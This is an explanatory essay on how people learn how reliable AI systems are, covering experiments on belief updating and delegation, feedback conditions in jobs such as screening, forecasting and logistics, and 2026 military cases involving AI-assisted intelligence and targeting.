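A person's expectation can move in the right direction and still move too little. To measure this, researchers need a standard for how much one hit or miss ought to count, and Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence, provides one. It treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a record of earlier outputs. If the person expects the system to be right with probability *p*, and this belief has the weight of *S* earlier outputs, then after *c* further hits and *f* further misses the new expectation should be

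(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Suppose a person believes an AI system is right 80 percent of the time and gives that belief a weight of 10, as if they had already seen eight hits and two misses. After one more miss, their estimate should fall to 8/11, or about 73 percent. After a hit instead, it should rise to 9/11, or about 82 percent. If the same belief had a weight of 100, it should fall only to about 79 percent after a miss. Whether a person is learning too slowly therefore depends on how firm their starting belief was.

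In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used this benchmark in an experiment with 240 American adults. Each participant worked with the same simulated AI assistant on three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when finding grammar errors, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten trials, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

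To find each person's *S*, the experimenters asked before each task what the person would expect of the AI after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. Somebody who starts at 80 percent and says a mistake would lower this to 60 has a weight of 60/(80 − 60) = 3. Somebody who says 73 instead has a weight of about 10.

Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. For each point the Bayesian expectation changed, theirs changed by 0.52 points on average, or by 0.47 to 0.49 under other ways of handling inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions. Someone with a belief of 80 percent and a weight of 10 would therefore drop to about 76 percent after a miss, instead of 73. After the ten grammar trials, of which the AI got three right, this person's estimate would be about 67 percent, compared with a Bayesian expectation of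 55 percent (11/20) and a real accuracy of 30 percent. Much of the remaining error comes from the firm, mistaken starting belief, which even an ideal learner would need far more than ten trials to correct.

Because the weights came from participants' own answers, the result means that people changed their minds roughly half as much as they had said they would. The slow learning also affected their decisions. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, and among those who rated it equally accurate, the ones with more confidence in themselves let it answer less often.

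Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Each additional 10 points in a participant's final estimate for one task went with a first estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, since a person who knows nothing else about a system can reasonably treat its record on one task as weak evidence about another. In this experiment, though, carrying beliefs over didn't help, because the experimenters had fixed the system's accuracy on each task in advance.

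### When reported beliefs don't move

The half-Bayesian rate is largely an average of many changes of zero and a smaller number of substantial ones, rather than a sign that everybody learns steadily but a little slowly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials. The participant's estimate did not change at all after the feedback on 67.3 percent of trials, and it changed by less than five points on 76.4 percent. Among the estimates that did change, the average change was close to the full Bayesian amount, with a slope of 0.949, compared with 0.494 for all trials together.

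The reanalysis reports the higher slope only as a description, because keeping only the estimates that changed leaves out small reactions and makes the remaining ones look stronger. The slope therefore doesn't show that people are good Bayesians once they start paying attention. The further the outcome was from what a participant had expected, the more likely the estimate was to change.

People may also learn from a trial without changing the estimate they report. They may round their answers, ignore changes that seem too small to report, or tire of answering the same question 30 times. For example, an ideal Bayesian learner might start with a belief of 80 percent and a weight of 10, and report only in multiples of ten. Over four straight hits her expectation rises to 81.8, 83.3, 84.6 and then 85.7 percent, but she reports 80 after each of the first three and 90 after the fourth.

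Rounding probably doesn't explain everything. Participants who never changed their estimates within any task began about as far from the AI's real accuracy as everyone else, with an average error of roughly 30 percentage points. By the end of each task they were still about 30 points off, while the others were within 21, so being right from the start can't explain why they kept the same estimates. It is unclear whether they failed to learn or learned but didn't report it, and a hospital or control room that surveyed its staff about an AI system would have the same trouble interpreting the answers.

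The design of the answer scale can also hide learning. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, note that a slider that starts at the person's previous answer may discourage small changes, because leaving it alone takes no effort. They reanalysed three experiments in which the slider reset to 50 percent each time. In these, 240 students classified 120 or 160 ships on a display with the help of an automated aid. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. After each classification, the students estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next ship.

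Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how the students arrived at their estimates. The Bayesian model, which assumes a fixed reliability and gives every past output equal weight, did poorly, because the students gave much more weight to what had just happened. The best overall was a model with two learning speeds. It keeps two running estimates, and after each output, each estimate *r* moves toward the outcome by a fixed fraction of the error:

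new *r* = *r* + *α* × (*g* − *r*).

The slow estimate's rate is around 0.03, and the fast one's is often 0.3 or more. The person normally answers from the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that the aid has changed.

Suppose both estimates start at 80 percent, the rates are 0.03 and 0.35, and the person switches from the slow estimate to the fast one when the gap exceeds 30 points. After one miss, the slow estimate is 78 percent and the fast one is 52, so the person answers 78. After a second miss, the estimates are 75 and 34, the gap exceeds 30 points, and the person answers 34. A hit then raises the estimates to 76 and 57, which narrows the gap to less than 30 points, and the person answers 76. An observer who saw only the answers might think the person had panicked and then forgotten about it, although the person followed the same rule throughout.

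This model may also help reconcile the students' strong reaction to recent events with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found. A Bayesian learner who assumes that a system never changes adjusts less with each output. Starting from a weight of 10, the learner closes 1/11 (about 9 percent) of the gap between expectation and outcome after the first output. After a little over 20 outputs, the learner closes only about 3 percent of the gap each time, which matches the slow estimate. Compared with this learner, a person who always learns at 3 percent would look too slow in a task of ten trials and too sensitive to recent events in a task of 160. Some of that sensitivity is useful when a system's reliability can change.

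The two-speed model fitted the largest number of students, but in every condition a model with no learning best described some students. Their share ranged from 7 to 47 percent of the students for whom one model clearly fitted best. It was highest when the change in the aid's accuracy was easy to miss, a temporary drop from 90 to 70 percent.

### Minutes of practice, cheap mistakes and instant truth

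These experiments offered much better conditions for learning than most jobs do, but they differed in what participants could learn. In the ship experiments, the aid's mistakes were unrelated to the type of ship, and Biswas and colleagues placed the AI's errors at random within each task. In both cases, participants could learn how often the system failed but not which outputs were wrong, so they could improve their calibration within a task but not their discrimination. Only Li and Steyvers gave people something that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the improvement was large.

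That cue was unusually reliable. Before rounding, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.998, while the internal probabilities of the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs below 0.8. With a cue that weak, many high-confidence answers are wrong and many low-confidence ones are right, so people can learn much less about the rule from each outcome.

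Li and Steyvers's participants had little practice and little money at stake. Half finished within about nine minutes. Each correct judgement earned one cent, so the difference in pay between guessing throughout and playing almost perfectly was less than 25 cents. Accepting a wrong answer cost no more than rejecting a right one. Of the answers that participants accepted at the end of the overconfident condition, about 83 percent were right. That is just above the 80 percent threshold of the Marvin game but far below the 99 percent in the intensive care example. People with more to lose might have been choosier, and more practice might have helped. Li and Steyvers did not test whether the learning lasted beyond the session or carried over to another system.

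Errors were also frequent. An AI that is right half the time makes about 25 mistakes in 50 trials, and the assistant in the three-task experiment made 12 in 30. An operator who handles 50 outputs a day from a system that is right 99 percent of the time would need about ten working weeks to see 25 mistakes.

People can learn that an AI is overconfident without learning which of its answers to doubt. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 60, 70 or 80 percent. Without feedback, only 26 percent of those with the overconfident AI and 29 percent of those with the underconfident one noticed that anything was wrong. In a second experiment, participants received feedback and were also told whether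 the AI was overconfident or underconfident. The proportions rose to 74 and 76 percent, but because participants received both kinds of help, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the feedback. Participants then relied less on the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, isolated the effect of feedback more cleanly. In one of their experiments, students discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of. When students had seen the correct answer after each conversation, 67 percent of those whose adviser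 had been right every time gave up their correct answer, compared with 21 percent of those whose adviser had been wrong every time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference within the range of chance.

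## Which jobs give operators usable feedback

Outside the laboratory, few operators see the correct answer right after making a decision. Some learn it within days, some only for certain outputs, and some never. Psychologists have long argued about when to trust a professional's intuition, which is a closely related question.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an intuition deserves confidence if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. The two expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

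In one of their examples, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but interviewers went through specific incidents with them and identified the cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A stock trader can have just as much experience and feel just as certain, but has little to learn because a stock's price already reflects the public information about it.

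Skill requires regular cues and feedback, but they do not guarantee it. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn which players would succeed, but many still gave too much weight to a player's looks. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. A monthly accuracy figure for an AI system may have just as little effect on how hospital staff judge its next output.

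Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones, where it is absent or biased. Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment was a meteorologist. His example for a wicked one was an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. To check, the physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had suspected and his hunches kept coming true.

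Hogarth and two colleagues later distinguished the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it, in a paper that Brooker (2019) recommends to engineers in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. They call the environment kind when the two settings match. By this definition, even perfectly accurate feedback can mislead operators if the cases they learned from differ from the ones they face later.

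### Judging the system instead of the task

Kahneman and Klein wrote about regularities in fires and sick infants. An operator judging an AI system needs regularities in the system's errors, which can be much easier or much harder to learn than the task itself.

Suppose software that warns a neonatal nurse about infections tends to fail when a laboratory result is several hours old. If the screen doesn't show the result's age, she can't learn when the software needs checking, however skilled she is with infants. She can still catch errors by examining the child herself. By contrast, a financial analyst may be able to learn where an AI assistant is unreliable, even though nobody can reliably predict stock prices. For example, the analyst can learn that it misreads tables in scanned company accounts, because checking the original document takes only a minute.

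Most jobs include some tasks that give usable feedback and some that don't. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they consider normal. Auditors, for example, may do well with accounts receivable but much less well with signs of fraud. An operator's sense of when an AI system is reliable is probably just as uneven. Somebody who has used a system for years on one kind of case may know no better than a newcomer how it handles another, and may not realize this.

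### What can go wrong with feedback

The amount of feedback an operator gets is easy to overestimate. If an operator handles *n* outputs a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the operator later learns the correct answer for a share *r*, the operator learns of about *n* × *e* × *r* errors a day. With 100 outputs a day, 2 percent of them wrong, and the correct answer available for one in ten, the operator learns of about 0.2 errors a day, or one per five-day week.

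Delay makes each of those errors less useful. If the same operator learns of an error 30 working days later, they will have handled another 3,000 outputs by then and probably forgotten what was odd about that one. A written record of the output helps only if it includes what the operator noticed at the time.

The feedback can also be false. Suppose a system and the follow-up check are each right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5 percent of cases. The system is wrong in half of these and the check is wrong in the other half (0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 percent of all cases each). So half of the "errors" reported to the operator are correct outputs, and an operator who looks for a pattern in them is partly learning where the check fails.

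Feedback is worse when the AI's output influences the check. A second doctor who reads a scan with the AI's answer already on the screen may agree with it out of deference to the software. Acting on an output can also change the outcome, as it did on the typhoid ward. If software correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse's treatment prevents it, the record shows a warning and no emergency, just as it would after a false alarm.

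Even when operators know the outcome, they may not know what caused it. A patient may receive the wrong dose because the software miscalculated it or because somebody entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. If a nurse blames the software for a data-entry error, she learns to distrust it on cases it handles well.

### Errors that never come back

In many jobs, whether anyone learns the truth depends on what the operator did with the output. Take a screener who works with an AI system that sorts scans into suspicious and clear. She sends every suspicious case for further tests and hears the results, but she never learns what became of the patients whose scans the AI cleared. Out of 10,000 scans, 100 show disease:

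| | Disease | No disease | Does the screener learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags the scan** | 80 | 495 | yes |
| **AI clears the scan** | 20 | 9,405 | no |

The AI is right on 9,485 of the 10,000 scans, or about 95 percent. The screener learns the outcome of 575 cases, and in 495 of them, or 86 percent, the AI raised a false alarm. She can fairly conclude that most of its alarms are false, but she has no evidence about how often it misses disease.

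Suppose the AI had cleared 200 patients with disease instead of 20. It would have found only 29 percent of the diseased patients (80 of 280) instead of 80 percent (80 of 100), but the screener's feedback would still have been 80 cases of disease and 495 false alarms. However talented or attentive she was, she could not use that feedback to tell the two systems apart.

Every error she hears about is a false alarm, so she also learns to doubt the AI's alarms but never its all-clears. She may start to dismiss some alarms without ordering tests, and then she won't learn whether those were right either. If alarms on dense tissue are right 14 percent of the time, like the rest, there is about a 47 percent chance that the first five she follows up will all be false. If she then decides that such alarms are worthless and stops ordering tests for them, she won't find out that some are right.

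Lenders have the opposite blind spot because they find out which approved borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The only mistakes they see are bad approvals, so a loan officer who learned only from those would become steadily stricter. Kahneman and Klein mention loan approval as a job in which algorithms have largely replaced human judgement.

A simple solution to the screener's problem is to have a second reader examine a random sample of the cleared scans. In a sample of 500, a reader who made no errors would find about one missed case with the better system and about eleven with the worse one. That difference is enough to tell the two systems apart, but finding no missed cases wouldn't show that the better system misses nothing, since about 35 percent of its samples of that size would contain none. Somebody also has to pay for the 500 extra readings. Without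 them, the misses are discovered only when patients develop symptoms, perhaps a year later and at another doctor's office.

### Hurricane forecasters

Hurricane forecasters can score the model forecasts they rejected as well as those they used, because a storm follows the same path whether or not they accept a forecast.

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm, with positions and wind speeds up to five days ahead. After the storm, its staff reconstruct the actual path, known as the best track, from aircraft, satellite and other observations. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same time. Since some storms are harder to predict than others, the center also compares each model's error, *e*, with the error of a simple statistical baseline, *b*:

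skill = 100 × (*b* − *e*) / *b*.

If the baseline is off by 200 nautical miles and the model by 120, the model's skill is 40 percent. The center scores its own official forecasts the same way. Comparing the forecasters' scores with a model's comes close to testing their sense of its reliability, because people who could tell the model's good forecasts from its bad ones should tend to beat it.

In June 2025, Google DeepMind gave the National Hurricane Center access to an experimental AI model for tropical cyclones. That October, the center's forecaster Philippe Papin wrote in a public forecast discussion that roughly 40 of the model's 50 simulations showed Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5, the highest category. He forecast very rapid strengthening to Category 4, but not Category 5, because the track was uncertain. Melissa reached Category 5 two days later. One storm isn't enough to judge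 whether his caution was a mistake, but he learned the outcome within days and could look up what the model had predicted.

By the end of the season, forecasters had a good deal of evidence about the model's track forecasts. In a preliminary comparison, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that its five-day forecasts were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, against about 360 for the US government's main global model. Forecasters had much less evidence about unusual storms, since only three of the Atlantic's 13 named storms in 2025 reached Category 5. A storm that lasts ten days produces about 40 forecasts, but forecasters learn far less from these than they would from 40 independent ones, because if the model is wrong about the winds around a storm on Monday morning, it will probably still be wrong about them that afternoon.

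Research gives some reason to think that weather forecasters use their feedback well. Kahneman and Klein say that forecasters typically refuse to make judgements outside their competence and know when colleagues elsewhere understand the local weather better, though this is Klein's impression of the experts he studied, not a measurement. Kahneman and Klein also cite research that found forecasters better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Similarly, a forecaster who has learned how an AI model errs in predicting a storm's track may know little about how it errs in predicting sudden strengthening.

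### Logistics planners

Klein also lists logistics specialists among the people who know the limits of their expertise. Their feedback appears as good as a forecaster's. A planner who accepts an AI system's delivery plan in the morning knows by evening which trucks were late.

But unlike a storm, a truck's arrival depends on what the planner decides. If she changes the route and the truck arrives half an hour late, she can't tell whether the original route would have been faster. Comparing the plans she accepted with the plans she changed doesn't help much either, because she may mostly step in on days with snow or a missing driver. Even if 5 percent of the accepted plans run late and 15 percent of the changed ones do, the changed plans might have done worse without her.

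Other people's skill can also hide the system's errors. A driver who knows that a loading bay closes at noon will swap two stops without telling the planner, and the flawed plan is recorded as a success. The planner could find out by asking the driver, who may be a better source of feedback than the arrival times.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot is automated but is not AI in the current sense, though its operators had to make the same kind of decision.

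In the first case, Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found other causes besides the misclassification, including the probable failure of the aircraft's identification signal and the battery's lack of communications that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. It also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

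*Patriot System Performance* (US Defense Science Board, 2005) describes a largely automatic operating procedure and operators trained to trust the software. It reports nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier can raise as many false alarms as true ones. If every flight had passed within range of a battery, one mistake per 4,500 flights would have produced about nine false alarms.

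Patriot crews had little chance to discover this for themselves. In peacetime nobody fires real missiles at them, so they have to learn from exercises, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had not practised the problem it faced. In Hogarth's terms, they learned in one setting and had to apply what they learned in another. Combat would have given them accurate feedback, but from only a handful of engagements, and their mistakes could kill people.

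### The Chinese ship

The false report in 2026 of nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship caused no deaths, and more is known about its origin than Keating's account suggests. CNN broke the story on 18 September, relying on four anonymous sources. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

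The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) relays what sources told CNN about the error. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and produced a false conclusion, and the analyst did not notice the mistake. The analyst then used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command, where it looked like any other report. The commanders who received it did not know they were relying on AI output, so they had no reason to apply whatever they had learned about chatbots.

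Someone caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026) credits an analyst at special operations command with finding that AI had generated the report, while the other two outlets refer only to officials. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and much harder to see the source.

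The feedback in this case was unusually good for intelligence work, because a dramatic claim led to an expensive operation and somebody rechecked the evidence. If the chatbot had instead described real weapons components as machine parts, no aircraft would have taken off and probably nobody would have checked. Analysts are in much the same position as the screener, and Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that lists intelligence analysts among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly.

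CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military had no standard joint guidelines for catching mistakes AI makes in selecting targets. Three senators have since demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

### The strike on the school in Minab

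On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled command and targeting system made by Palantir, but its role in the strike is disputed. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the causes Bloomberg reported as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The article's headline implies a much larger role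 for AI than that list does. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus has said that AI helped with the targeting but that he believes a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that the model mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports and that people still direct the targeting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published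 its findings by late November.

More than one of these accounts could be true. Maven could have recommended the site, a person could have approved it, and the error could have been in an old image that both relied on. But the accounts would teach operators different things. If the recommendation was poor given the data, operators should be more suspicious of Maven's recommendations. If the data was out of date, they should check the age of the imagery, whoever or whatever proposes the target. According to Keating, Palantir later changed the system to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, which is consistent with the outdated data explanation but doesn't prove it.

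Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the strike was American, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* (2026), an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. President Trump nevertheless publicly blamed Iran. It is not publicly known whether the people who had worked on the target received any useful explanation.

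Minab was only one of about 1,000 targets the US military struck that day. The strike there drew reporters, a United Nations mission and a Pentagon review because so many children died. If a missile hits an empty warehouse by mistake, the operator may see no sign of the error and take the strike for a success.

Outside investigators sometimes supply part of the missing record, but slowly. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. It appeared in November 2026, years after those trials, when few of the analysts involved were probably still using the version of the system it describes.

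## Why people expect failures in the wrong places

Even an operator who gets quick and accurate feedback sees an AI system handle only a small share of the cases it could be given, so she has to generalise from those to judge its next output. Most people do this much as they would with a colleague. They assume that someone who can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones, and that someone who is good at one branch of a subject is probably good at the rest. These assumptions work fairly well for people but often fail for AI systems.

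### What one answer suggests about the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, *x′*. The difference between this probability and the person's earlier estimate is how much the answer to *x′* changed their expectation for *x*.

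To measure it, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and drew most of the later pairs from the tenth it rated most likely to do so. As a result, the final collection of 18,972 judgements contains far more changes of belief than random pairs would have produced.

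Changes in belief were partly predictable. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their minds with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). They also suggest that a wrong answer to a simple question about colours often affects how well people expect the model to do in chemistry, while a correct answer rarely does. People seem to assume that a model that fails an easy question will fail harder ones too.

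This way of generalising can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user of the weaker model soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, but a user of the stronger one may conclude that it can do all of mathematics.

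With a hundred questions of each kind, the stronger model then gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so its accuracy in use is 67 percent, while the weaker model's is 100 percent. Whether the stronger model's user is worse off depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, both users finish with 100 points. If it loses four times as many, as in the Marvin game, the weaker model's user still finishes with 100 points, but the stronger model's user finishes with minus 200.

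Vafa and colleagues then looked for the same effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would expect of each. For every pair of questions they calculated

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, *b* is the person's expectation, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. They averaged the results and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. An *α* of 99 corresponds to the 99 percent threshold of the intensive care example. When both kinds of answer counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, lowest (0.466). With *α* at 99, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca first (0.392).

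That reversal is weak evidence that capable models are more dangerous. The gap at the 99 percent threshold is tiny. Almost all of the score there comes from questions the model got wrong, and people would have given either model a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those correctly. The rescaling also removes GPT-4's main advantage, that it made fewer errors. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from their ranking.

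In one example, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions the players in a football match had swapped, then failed a question with almost the same wording. Survey respondents who saw the first answer became more confident that Llama-2 would get the second question right, as almost anyone would.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a rule that would explain many of these generalisations. People treat an AI system as having a single level of ability, and they judge how hard a task is for the system largely by how hard it is for people. In their model, the difficulty a person perceives is

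*λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for the AI),

where *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the person projects human difficulty onto the machine.

When judging people, it is sound to treat failure on an easy question as a worse sign than failure on a hard one. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils get 98 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 80 and 20 percent right. If the pupil fails a hard question, the chance that the pupil is strong falls from 50 to 33 percent. If the pupil instead fails an easy question, it falls to 9 percent. But if a system fails easy and hard questions equally often, failing an easy question is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

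In August 2023, ChatGPT's errors in school mathematics had little to do with how hard people found the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school test to ChatGPT and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, and it failed about a fifth of the questions that nearly all the adults could solve and about a fifth of those that hardly any could.

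The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten of the questions, and 222 others to predict the success of a random person. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a question, the expected success rate fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest questions and 65 percent of the hardest. Their average expectation of 80 percent almost exactly matched ChatGPT's actual success rate, but they were wrong about which questions it would fail.

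Seeing one of ChatGPT's answers changed expectations in the same way. A success raised them more if people found the question hard, by about 1.6 points for every ten points of difficulty. A failure lowered them more if people found the question easy, though this effect was half as large. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this irrational. Human difficulty is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows little about a system, but it becomes a problem when people stick to that guess despite evidence against it.

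### Good at one thing, good at everything

A person who believes in a single level of ability tends to use an AI system for everything or for nothing. They reason that if the system beats people at one kind of task, it is more able and should beat them at other kinds too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone with *λ* = 1 never settles on using the AI for only one of two kinds of task, however much evidence they collect.

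In a test of this prediction, participants gave each of 60 mathematics problems to either a random person or the AI, then saw whether it was solved. On the 30 blue problems, which were at grade-school level, people solved 78 percent and the AI 66 percent. On the 30 green problems, which were at high-school level, people solved 23 percent and the AI again 66 percent. Finally, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each colour. Giving the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI would get 14.4 of the 20 solved on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

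Fifty-nine participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its example answer, while 58 others saw a nameless "black box". In the Morgan group, 34 percent gave the AI all the work and 55 percent found the best way to divide it, compared with 15 and 73 percent in the black box group. The more human presentation apparently encouraged people to judge the AI as they would judge a person.

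Projection doesn't explain all the mistakes. A participant who gave 15 blue problems to each side would see the AI do at least as well as the people about 30 percent of the time by luck. The contrast between the two presentations is better evidence than the 34 percent itself, but it comes from small groups. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants were also less likely to give everything to the black box, but they were no more likely to find the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they labelled the problems by school level the second time.

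Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found a similar belief in general ability and compared it directly with beliefs about people. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and a partner's, who was either another person or an AI. The experimenters chose language models about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so any difference in how participants judged the two had to come from the participants.

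Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points and another person to beat it by only 0.8. Two thirds of participants saw the true scores after every set, and their estimates changed mainly over the first four to six sets. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

They learned even less about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. After the first round, participants with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, although they had been underestimating it at mathematics and video games. By the last round, their estimates for each topic were still close to the overall average. This fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people carry beliefs over from one task to another. Participants had only four sets per topic to judge from. They had no more evidence about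 human partners, whose scores varied between topics in nearly the same way, yet they treated those partners' abilities as much more separate.

### Strange mistakes

People also react to how odd a mistake looks. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. The site's staff check Dewey's answers in advance, and the software picks the stored answer that best matches a user's question, so when it fails, it gives good advice about something the user didn't ask.

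In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers and then two with useless ones. Other parents had already rated the useless answers, so the researchers could pair answers that were equally useless but differed in strangeness. For example, when asked about the best brand of car seat, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food.

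Trust fell 75 percent more after the stranger mistakes. At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and one to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the stranger mistakes, 39 percent chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second used Dewey, which is only about 6 and 15 people.

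Strange mistakes are usually safer for an operator than plausible ones because they are easier to notice. A parent who asks an AI system for a car seat and is shown baby food will see the error, but might not notice if the answer almost fits the question. People who lose trust mainly over absurd errors are judging the system by the errors they are most likely to catch.

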